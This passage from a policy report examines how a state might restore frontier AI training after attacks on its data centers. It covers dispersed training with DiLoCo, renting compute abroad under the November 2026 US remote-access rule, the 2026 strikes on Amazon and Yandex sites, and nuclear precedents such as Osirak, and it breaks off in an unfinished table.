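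Sites exchange data once every *H* steps instead of at every step. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also shortens each number to four bits and sends the model in pieces while training continues. If *H* is 50, two sites training Beam this way would need about 13 gigabits per second on average instead of 2,600. Many mid-sized data centers could reach that rate over ordinary commercial links.

However, the copies drift apart as they train on different data, and averaging their separate changes works less well than calculating one change jointly. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central weakness, although it also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training for the same amount of compute. Rounding the updates to fewer bits can also harm training. In Reddy's simulation of a tiny model, four-bit updates raised the error by 1.8% after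 40 rounds and by 86% after 640. The problem disappeared when the coordinator applied exactly the same rounded update as the sites did.

Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, suits a damaged country better, because no site has to wait for another. The coordinator merges whatever updates have arrived, and a site that drops out can catch up later. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight such groups did useful work 88% of the time. Douillard and colleagues also combined two generations of Google chips, whose speeds differed by about a fifth, with little or no loss of quality. But both generations belong to one chip family, so the test doesn't show how well Nvidia and Amazon chips would work together.

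In another experiment, researchers trained a model of 2 billion parameters on four groups of chips and borrowed more for part of the run. Twelve extra groups cut the training time by 38% with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 20% with ordinary training. Four extra groups still cut it by a quarter with Decoupled DiLoCo, but saved no time with ordinary training. A state could therefore use chips that are free only at night, or that their owners release one site at a time.

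### The largest dispersed runs

As of March 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest completed training run over the open internet, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Participants used a method related to DiLoCo, taking 30 local steps per round and then sending only the most important changes, at two bits each. This shrank the updates more than 146-fold. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, needed 8.3 minutes of communication per round for a much smaller model.

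The table's compute estimate for each run uses a common rule of thumb, six calculations per parameter per token. The table compares each estimate with Grok 4, the largest known run in Epoch AI's data, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

| Run | Parameters | Where the chips were | Reported loss | Compute relative to Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | Several company clusters each | Not published | Not published |
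| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 20 participants on the internet | 5.5% of the time | 1/1,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Participants on the internet | 8.3 minutes per round | 1/8,000 |
| Largest Decoupled DiLoCo test | 9 billion | Eight groups of Google chips | No clear loss of quality | 1/65,000 |

Covenant-72B scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, on a common test of general knowledge. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, describes about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200s each, or about 160 chips, equivalent to about 400 H100s. BlockEden.xyz counts more than 70 participants, perhaps because people joined and left during the run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found a similar thousandfold gap between earlier models trained over the internet and the frontier. Most of the gap comes from how little hardware volunteers have,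 so it is a poor guide to what a government could do with hundreds of thousands of chips.

A state might have 20 surviving sites with 20,000 chips each, joined by good fiber. Each site must hold a full copy of the model and its optimizer data. For a trillion-parameter model, this takes 14 TB, which fits in the memory of about 75 B200s, so even fairly small sites could take part. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but their largest model had only about 10 billion parameters. A team trying the method for the first time after an attack could lose months to faults that appear only in large training runs.

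### Which work to scatter

Much of a project's work doesn't need linked sites. Small experiments are the easiest to spread across sites, because each one can run at a single site and only the results need to be shared. Inference, which includes generating training data, is nearly as easy to spread out. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* points out that it doesn't require the large, centralized sites that big pre-training runs do.

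Reinforcement learning takes more coordination. Scattered sites can run the model on practice tasks and send back the attempts, which are small because they are mostly text. A central cluster then adjusts the weights and sends out a new copy. For a trillion-parameter model the new copy is 2 TB, so sites with slow links would spend part of their time practising with an outdated version. Still, most of the work is running the model, and that could move to smaller sites.

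Spreading computers across many sites most hampers the pre-training of a new, very large model and the big trial runs that developers use to test its design first. A state would do best to reserve its largest surviving cluster for these and send all other work to smaller sites, which would also be harder to destroy in a second attack. The project could then keep testing ideas and improving its existing models almost as before. Its next large model would take longer, unless the surviving cluster was big enough or the engineers had already learned to train across many sites.

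## Could the state rent computing power abroad?

Pooling depends on the chips that survive at home, but the state could also try to rent chips in other countries. Those would probably survive, and engineers can use them over a network. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that training can take place almost anywhere. A model that answers customers, by contrast, works better near them. If the attacker also cut the undersea cables, a few engineers could fly out with a checkpoint on a hard disk.

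A state could restart some of its work abroad within days if it found available chips and a country willing to host it. The United States would have willing hosts, but most of its allies have few AI chips. China already rents a lot of compute abroad, mostly on American-designed chips, and the United States has been trying to stop this since November 2026.

### Ways to get compute abroad

The simplest way to get computing power abroad is to rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, though usually only small numbers are available this way. For large training runs, developers lease whole clusters, often for years. Some companies also own data centers abroad. An allied government could lend its own machines or, more usefully, order cloud companies on its territory to serve the attacked state first.

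| Route | Earliest start | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly cloud rental | Hours | Few large blocks are free |
| Lease of a running cluster | Days to weeks | The present users have to leave |
| Lease of newly delivered chips | 3 to 6 months | Installation and testing |
| Company's existing sites abroad | Days | Its customers there lose service |
| New data center abroad | About 2 to 3½ years | Power and permits |
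| Help from an allied government | Weeks | Politics, and few chips to give |

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives the time for newly delivered chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new data center takes 22 months in the UAE, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, not counting early planning. The other times are rough guesses, though Anthropic's quick start at Colossus 1 supports the guess for clusters that are already running.

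The amount of free capacity is hard to estimate. King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, then subtracts chips in China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips that leading American developers use. That leaves about 9 million for rent, but most of these already have customers, and many are in the United States, where an attack could destroy them. Capacity was also getting scarcer in late 2026. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that resell rented compute were finding it harder to get enough.

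An attacked state would therefore have to displace other users, and it could afford to outbid them. In late November 2026, one of Nvidia's B300 chips rented for $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At that price, 100,000 of them, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, would cost about $525 million a month. Finding that many in one place would be harder than paying for them, and a foreign cloud company that broke contracts with other customers to supply them could face lawsuits unless its own government protected it.

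### How Chinese companies train abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were barred from importing, because American export controls restricted where chips could be shipped but not who could use them over a network.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several Chinese companies gaining access to chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train models for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to nearly 40,000 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that the two companies used H20s, a weaker Nvidia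 chip that the United States had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in April 2025.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is the most disputed case. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the company had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia GB300 chips, "likely to train its AI models", and had broken export rules. Moonshot did not respond, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The company later approached European cloud companies, mainly about inference but also about training clusters (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

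The known deals are small beside the largest American clusters. Tan notes that INF Tech's chips could fine-tune a frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. In total, however, China rents a lot of compute. King thinks Chinese companies probably rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and cites a simulation by ChinaTalk analysts that gave about 1 million. China had about 2 million at home at the end of 2025, so 670,000 rented would be a quarter of its total. The Institute for Progress separately estimates the rented share at 23% in 2026 and possibly 32% in 2027. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites that estimate and adds that two thirds of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia.

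Chinese companies also own sites abroad. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and as much as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. ByteDance has data centers in Finland. But owning a data center doesn't give a company the right to fill it with the best chips, because the US Commerce Department's export control bureau confirmed in May 2026 that advanced chips for companies headquartered in China need a license even outside China (BIS 2026).

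### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its controls to remote use. BIS (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

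The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is about 15,800. The limit for all of a data center's Chinese customers together is therefore about 760 H100s. Sites networked to work as one count as a single data center. INF Tech's chips alone would total more than seven times the threshold.

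Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

Some effects appeared within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia (The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Nvidia had already begun to require its cloud partners to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). After the rule, it told partners in Southeast Asia that shipments would stop temporarily (Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia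 Tightens Supply*). Asian data centers began offering the capacity to Americans, and the rent for a B300 fell by 7% in less than a month.

The effect on Chinese models is less certain. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. No release has tested this forecast. The article also reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, may slip to 2027. One source blames the rule for part of the expected delay, but says the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size. Losing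 overseas compute seems likely to slow Chinese developers considerably but not stop them.

Enforcement depends largely on the companies that rent out the chips. Tan notes that customers can hide behind shell companies, disguise their location, or split a large run among several clusters. Providers could look at what their customers run but generally say they don't. King is not aware of any provider that tells the American government how much it rents to Chinese companies. A company could easily keep small experiments and inference below the limit. But to use 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, it would need about 130 separate data centers, and connecting them to train one model might make them count as a single data center.

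Congress may make the restrictions harder to reverse. The Remote Access Security Act would define remote use of chips as an export and let BIS penalize cloud companies that break the rules. It would also cover data centers inside the United States, over which BIS has little power. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. A revised version had passed the House by May 2026, but it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. The new rule could also change. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, and Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on trade talks before the truce between the United States and China ends on January 10.

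### An attacked United States and an attacked China

The table covers a scenario in which an attack destroys 80% of a country's compute at home. Its figures are in H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, when about 2.9 million were running outside the United States and China. The scenario assumes that the United States could get half of them and that all of China's existing leases continue.

| | United States | China |
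| --- | --- | --- |
| At home before the attack | 11.5 million | 2 million |
| At home afterwards | 2.3 million | 400,000 |
| Abroad | 1.4 million | 670,000 |
| Total as a share of the old home level | 32% | 54% |

China would gain more from foreign compute relative to its size, but only if the leases continued. If the United States or an ally had carried out the attack, it would be very unlikely to license them, and China would be back to 20%. China couldn't easily rent Chinese chips abroad either, because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers don't make enough even for China.

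The American gain is smaller than it looks, because American companies already use some of those 2.9 million chips. Still, 30% of them would replace all the compute OpenAI was using for research. American companies can keep buying chips for Southeast Asia under the new rule, so they may also take over much of the space that Chinese tenants leave.

Close allies could contribute less than their wealth suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe together seem to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle site alone. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large working clusters. The Gulf may soon have more capacity. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that a host could use such sites as leverage over the United States in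 a dispute, and that the United States might have to promise to defend them. The Gulf sites would be a useful reserve after an attack on American soil, but they would be a liability in a war with Iran.

### What the host country risks

A country that hosts computing for an attacked state earns money but may become a target itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center full of Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. Most of that goes to the operator, while the host's population bears the risk of an attack. Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran's military has also publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE.

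An attacker would also have reason to hold back, because bombing a data center in Finland or Japan could bring NATO or the United States into the war. A host with a strong defense guarantee can therefore accept more risk than a neutral country such as Malaysia. The Hague Convention of 1907 lets neutral states leave their telegraph and telephone lines open to countries at war if they treat both sides alike, but it is unclear whether this extends to training a military power's AI.

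Economic pressure would be less drastic than bombing. The United States can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips from any country that hosts computing for China. This would work slowly, because the chips already there would keep running, and a government friendly to China might accept the loss for a few months. China could also pressure countries that host computing for the United States, because it makes 93% of the world's magnets. When the United States extended export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures.

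### Weights on foreign machines

To train or run a model abroad, a state has to put the weights there. Brookings lists foreign spies and insiders among the threats, and notes that even an ally's laws may force a company to hand over data. Encryption protects stored files, but the chips need unencrypted weights to do their calculations. Recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted everywhere outside the processor, which makes theft harder, though someone with physical access to the machines has more chances to find a flaw.

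The state could reduce the risk by sending only less sensitive work abroad, such as small experiments and running models it has already released, and keeping its unreleased models on surviving clusters at home. That would work for the United States if enough of its large clusters survived. Developers that publish their weights, as Z.ai often does, have less to lose from theft, since a thief would get the weights only a few months early.

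China would also have to worry about what its providers can see. American law allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States. If a Chinese project rented from an American company's data center in Asia after an attack, the United States could learn which work the project had restarted and where.

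## What happened to the data centers struck in 2026?

The recovery times above are estimates, based mostly on construction records, chip deliveries and file sizes. Two series of strikes in 2026 give some direct evidence. In March, Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. In October, Ukraine hit data centers in Russia, including two that housed the supercomputers of the technology company Yandex. Neither company is known to have been training a frontier model at these sites. But both had to find out what had survived, move what they could and restore their services, as an AI program would after a similar attack.

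### Amazon in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby. In its updates that week, Amazon described structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from firefighting, which could have affected even servers that the explosions and fires didn't reach.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The strikes disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE. Amazon's main file storage service can survive the loss of one zone but not two, so it began to fail even for customers who had followed the usual advice to spread their data within the region. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages.

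Amazon urged customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to other regions. Customers who already had copies elsewhere could move fairly easily by starting new virtual machines (rented shares of a server) in another country and loading the copies. Customers whose only copy was in a damaged building had to wait. In September, six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not restore the data and resources at two of the sites.

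The customers who moved did so more easily than a frontier project could, because an ordinary bank or app needs only a tiny part of Amazon's worldwide capacity and another region can usually host it. A project looking for 100,000 AI chips would have to displace other users.

### The strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine, offers email, taxi, file storage and cloud services, and trains its own language models. Ukrainian drones hit its data center in Sasovo on the night of October 7–8, the one in Kaluga the following night, and the one in Vladimir on the night of October 10–11, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). After the strikes, the company had lost normal use of three of its six data centers.

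The attacks then spread to other companies. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) lists strikes on a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and on one in the Leningrad region belonging to VK, which owns the social network VKontakte. Sberbank's systems reportedly kept working normally. Much less is known about these two strikes than about those on Yandex.

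ServerNews reported that Sasovo housed two of Yandex's supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed the third, Galushkin. Chervonenkis is Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer and ranked 19th in the world in 2021. According to Yandex's figures from that year, the three machines had about 3,800 Nvidia A100s in total, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has more than a thousand times as much compute.

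### Were the supercomputers damaged?

The first assessments were pessimistic. On October 15, Meduza published an article by T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, which had interviewed four computing specialists. All four were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. They said soot could have short-circuited electronics or corroded connections even in racks the flames had not reached. According to the article, all three supercomputers were out of service indefinitely, cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. It also suggested that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

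Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that Yandex first commented on the machines on October 26. The company said all three were undamaged and that it had removed them from their old locations and was setting them up at new ones. It told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, that it would put them at separate sites, which is possible because they are independent clusters. They will continue to support Yandex's services and train its language models.

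Some press reports still call the supercomputers damaged. They may be relying on the early assessments, which were informed guesses about what fires do to electronics. Yandex, which says the machines were undamaged, had access to them, but it also had reasons to reassure customers and investors and to deny Ukraine a success. No outsider has published an inspection or a new speed test. Yandex's account seems more likely to be right, since it would have had little reason to move three wrecked supercomputers, but it could have called them "undamaged" even if some parts were faulty or they needed a lot of cleaning.

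It is also unclear whether the machines are running again. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes Yandex on what the machines will do "once brought back online", so they were evidently still off on October 26. There was no public report by early December that they had restarted. The outage therefore lasted at least 18 days at Sasovo and 15 at Vladimir, and may have lasted eight weeks or more.

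If Yandex's account is right, the soot forecast was wrong and nobody needs to replace these chips. This would help Russia in particular, because it has trouble getting new ones.

### Moving a cluster

A rough calculation shows why Yandex could move its supercomputers so soon. With eight A100s in each server, the three machines would have about 470 servers. Nvidia's own eight-A100 server weighs a little over 120 kg and draws at most 6.5 kW. If Yandex's are similar, all 470 weigh less than 60 tonnes and need about 3 MW, not counting cooling or storage. A few trucks could carry them, and many ordinary data centers could supply that much power.

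The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 would be harder to move because it would mean finding a site with 139 MW of power and enough cooling. Where such a site exists, installation can be fast, as it was in Memphis. The GPUs fill about 12,500 servers, which would weigh around 1,600 tonnes. That is about 80 truckloads by weight, and perhaps several times as many with careful packing. A state could transport them within days or weeks if the roads were open.

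So a state that salvages its chips could avoid waiting for new ones, but it would still have to wait for power. A government that wants to be able to move its clusters would do better to prepare empty data halls with working electricity than to buy spare chips, which cost more and go out of date sooner.

Engineers also have to remove the chips before rain, frost or another attack ruins them, and test each one before relying on it. Yandex has not published how many parts it rejected or how long packing and testing took. Those numbers would make it much easier to estimate how much of a larger cluster an owner could save.

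### Services came back first

Yandex restored its services much faster than its buildings. By October 14, it had moved critical services to backup sites while the damaged equipment was still out of use, according to the security news site SecurityLab. The whole industry was helping to rescue the company, according to the site's headline, and the digital ministry was preparing reserve sites for servers. On October 29, three weeks after the first strike, the business newspaper Vedomosti reported that the key functions of all Yandex services were working again.

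Yandex Disk, which stores people's files and photographs, took longer. In late October some of its functions still did not work in a browser, and the company was still moving capacity (Сергеева, 2026, *Яндекс восстановил доступ к 96% данных на Диске*). By November 19 users could again upload photographs automatically from their phones, download whole folders and play videos, according to the business daily Коммерсантъ (*«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры*, 2026). At a company conference in early December, Alexander Zinchenko, technical director of the division that runs Disk, said that the service had lost no data, the business site RB.ru reported.

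| Date in 2026 | Days since the first strike | What Yandex had recovered | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 14 | 6 | Critical services, running from backup sites | SecurityLab |
| October 28 | 20 | Access to 96% of the data on Disk | Сергеева |
| October 29 | 21 | Key functions of all services | Vedomosti |
| November 19 | 42 | Access to 99.55% of the data on Disk | Коммерсантъ |
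| December 2 | 55 | Access to 99.9% of the files on Disk | RB.ru |

The inaccessible share of Disk fell from 4% to 0.45% in 22 days and to 0.1% in another 13, roughly halving every week. (Vedomosti separately reported on December 2 that 99.99% was accessible, which would mean a faster finish.) The last few percent therefore took longer to restore than most of the rest. A few missing files could stall an AI project for weeks if one of them was the only recent checkpoint of its next model, though they would hardly matter to a service with millions of users.

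Replacing the broken equipment will take longer still. In mid-October, Radio Svoboda reported a forecast that deliveries could take up to half a year, so Yandex may be waiting for some replacements until about April 2027. In the meantime, it can run its services on ordinary servers at other sites. Companies usually have some spare servers and can free more by switching off less important functions. A training cluster can't be replaced this way unless its owner has another one.

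Yandex's apps were working by the end of October, but they were a poor measure of its recovery. Its supercomputers had still been off a few days earlier, and the equipment forecast had more than five months left. A working chatbot would likewise be weak evidence that an AI company could train a new model after an attack.

### The data that nobody could restore

Yandex Cloud, which rents out computing and storage to businesses, fared worse than Disk. On November 10 Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customers' data there and could not restore the other 2.84%. It blamed critical damage to equipment and the lack of backups on its platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost no data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

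Meduza estimates from the cloud division's 2025 results that the loss could be roughly 100,000 TB. That is more than a hundred times what the South Korean government lost in the Daejeon fire, and would take about three months to copy over a 100-gigabit link. The estimate is uncertain because Yandex did not say how much data its percentages cover, how it calculated them, or how many customers lost data (EconoTimes, *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable*, 2026). Some customers may also have kept copies outside Yandex Cloud and so lost less than the figure suggests.

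A model's weights are far smaller and easier to copy, but that helps only if someone has copied them in advance. Before the strikes, Yandex Cloud customers had to switch on backups themselves. Yandex now turns them on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can still opt out, according to ServerNews. A government could similarly require AI developers to keep a distant copy of every important model unless they have a good reason not to.

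Disk and the cloud probably fared differently because Yandex looked after the copies of Disk data, while cloud customers had to arrange their own. Yandex says it lost nothing on Disk. On October 18 Oraz Durdyev, the head of a Russian association of digital platforms, told the state broadcaster Vesti that Yandex and Sberbank had recovered quickly because they keep synchronized data on servers in different places. His explanation fits the results, though he represents the industry and Disk was still far from fully restored at the time.

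The number of copies matters more in an attack than in an accident, because an attacker can hit several sites at once. Suppose an owner keeps copies of a file at two of six sites, chosen at random, and an attack destroys three of the six. Three of the 15 possible pairs of sites lie entirely within the destroyed group, so the owner has a 20% chance of losing both copies. A third copy at another site cuts the risk of losing every copy to 5%. The file survives if one of the copies is in a country that the attacker does not attack.

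### Copies at home and copies abroad

Russia has made that last option difficult. Since 2015 its law has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside the country. This protects the data from foreign governments and keeps it accessible to the Russian state, but also exposes it to Ukrainian drones. Yandex is now spreading its cloud over more sites in the Russian regions, according to ServerNews, and Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* describes the new locations as secret. More sites should make each strike less damaging, but they are all in a country at war, and Ukraine may find some of them.

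About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, by contrast, Ukraine's parliament had passed a law that let the government move data to the cloud. Amazon then sent portable storage devices to help with the transfer, and within months it had helped save more than 10,000 TB of data from ministries, universities and companies. The copies were stored abroad, so they would survive if Russian missiles destroyed servers in Kyiv.

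Storing backups abroad does not guarantee their safety either. Iran struck buildings belonging to the same company that had rescued Ukraine's records, and a business with its backup in the UAE could have lost it. Ukraine's copies were safer in the European Union because Russia had strong reasons not to attack the EU.

Russia's rule covers personal data, not model weights, so it would not by itself stop an AI developer from storing a model abroad. But most governments would worry far more about losing control of their best weights than of a population register, so they might forbid storing weights abroad. Encrypting the foreign copy and keeping the keys at home would ease that worry.

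### How far the two cases apply to AI

Both cases suggest that an attacker can't tell how much damage it has done by seeing a data center burn. At Yandex's struck sites, some storage was beyond repair, while the supercomputers apparently only needed to be moved. The four specialists seem to have overestimated the damage even though they knew the technology well. A state that attacks a rival's training cluster could likewise expect a delay of years when the chips are already on their way to another site. It could also underestimate the damage, since services may be back online even though the cluster is ruined.

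A strike on a large AI site could still do more damage than Yandex suffered. The three supercomputers are air-cooled, small by current standards, and spread over two sites. A modern cluster packs far more chips into each hall and depends on a large liquid-cooling system. A leak or a sudden loss of cooling might damage chips that survived the explosion. But a large campus has many separate buildings, and a fire in one wouldn't necessarily reach the others. Neither the Gulf strikes nor the Russian ones show which effect would be stronger.

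Sanctions and the continuing war also make Yandex slower to rebuild than a rich state with a free choice of suppliers would be. Yandex has to buy equipment through a restricted market and find sites that Ukraine is less likely to hit. An American company could order the same servers from the manufacturer and put them into a half-finished data hall. But if it had lost hundreds of thousands of AI chips instead of a few thousand servers, it might wait as long as Yandex.

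Almost all the figures on losses and recovery come from the companies themselves, and Amazon and Yandex both want to keep their customers. ServerNews notes that both temporarily stopped charging for affected cloud services. Yandex has also withdrawn its annual revenue forecast, evidently because the financial damage was too large or too uncertain to keep it. Its next annual accounts may show the physical damage more clearly, because the company would normally have to write off equipment it can't repair.

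## How did nuclear programs recover from Osirak and Stuxnet?

The data centers struck in 2026 have had less than a year to recover, so they show little about the long-term effects of an attack. Two older attacks on nuclear programs show more. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Iraq never rebuilt it, but started a much larger secret program that was probably a few years from a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it. In 2009 and 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet apparently wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium plant at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium rose.

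### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, which is expensive and hard to hide. A chemical plant must then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

The other route starts with natural uranium, only about 0.7% of which is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share to a few percent for power stations or about 90% for weapons. Most modern plants enrich uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them in groups called cascades. But centrifuges fit into ordinary buildings, and a state can spread them over several sites.

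Most countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

### What Israel destroyed

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and was considering nuclear weapons by 1971, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980. On June 7, 1981, before it had started running, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French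 civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made ranged from about 1 kg a year (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel). They all assume that Iraq would have evaded the inspectors, which Reiter thinks unlikely. French technicians were always working at the site. Making plutonium would also have used noticeably more fuel, and France, the only supplier, could have stopped delivering it. France was also developing a fuel that was less useful for weapons and might have switched to supplying only that.

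Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, trusted the inspections less. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months after the Iranian raid, and critics thought it could produce plutonium between visits. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout those months, and that the IAEA accounted for all the fuel afterwards.

Experts also disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons program before the raid. Saddam Hussein called the reactor purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon in 1975, and a former Iraqi scientist says Saddam ordered his staff to build a bomb in December 1979. But in *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist". She writes in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later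 got a better reactor without inspections. Both accounts could be true if Saddam wanted a bomb but had not yet organized a serious effort to build one. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarizes her research, describes the program before the raid as drifting.

### The program after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret, and he later put him in charge of the program. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures may be too high, because Reiter relies partly on former Iraqi scientists, and one of the main ones, Khidhir Hamza, has a reputation for exaggerating.

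Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught Iraq to disperse and disguise its new sites.

Iraq never replaced the Osirak reactor. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for a new one, but France declined to build it. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor of its own, hoping to use pumps, heat exchangers and generators salvaged from Osirak. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq gave it up around 1988, reportedly because it was competing with uranium enrichment for resources.

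Enrichment was slow as well. Iraq tried several methods before settling on centrifuges, using technology from West Germany. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar thought these would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that there would be enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more every year by 1997. Iraqi scientists had also not solved several problems in the weapon's design. Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq stood "on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability" in 1991, which seems to overstate the progress of a program with one working centrifuge.

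### Did the raid delay Iraq or speed it up?

Nobody knows when Iraq would have had a bomb without the raid, or when it would have had one after the raid if there had been no war. The table gives a rough idea of the raid's possible effect, using the estimates Reiter collected. It is based on the assumptions that the reactor would have started in early 1982, that a bomb needs 5 kg of plutonium, and that without the war Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium in 1994, as Jafar expected.

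| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Enough for one bomb without the raid | Effect of the raid |
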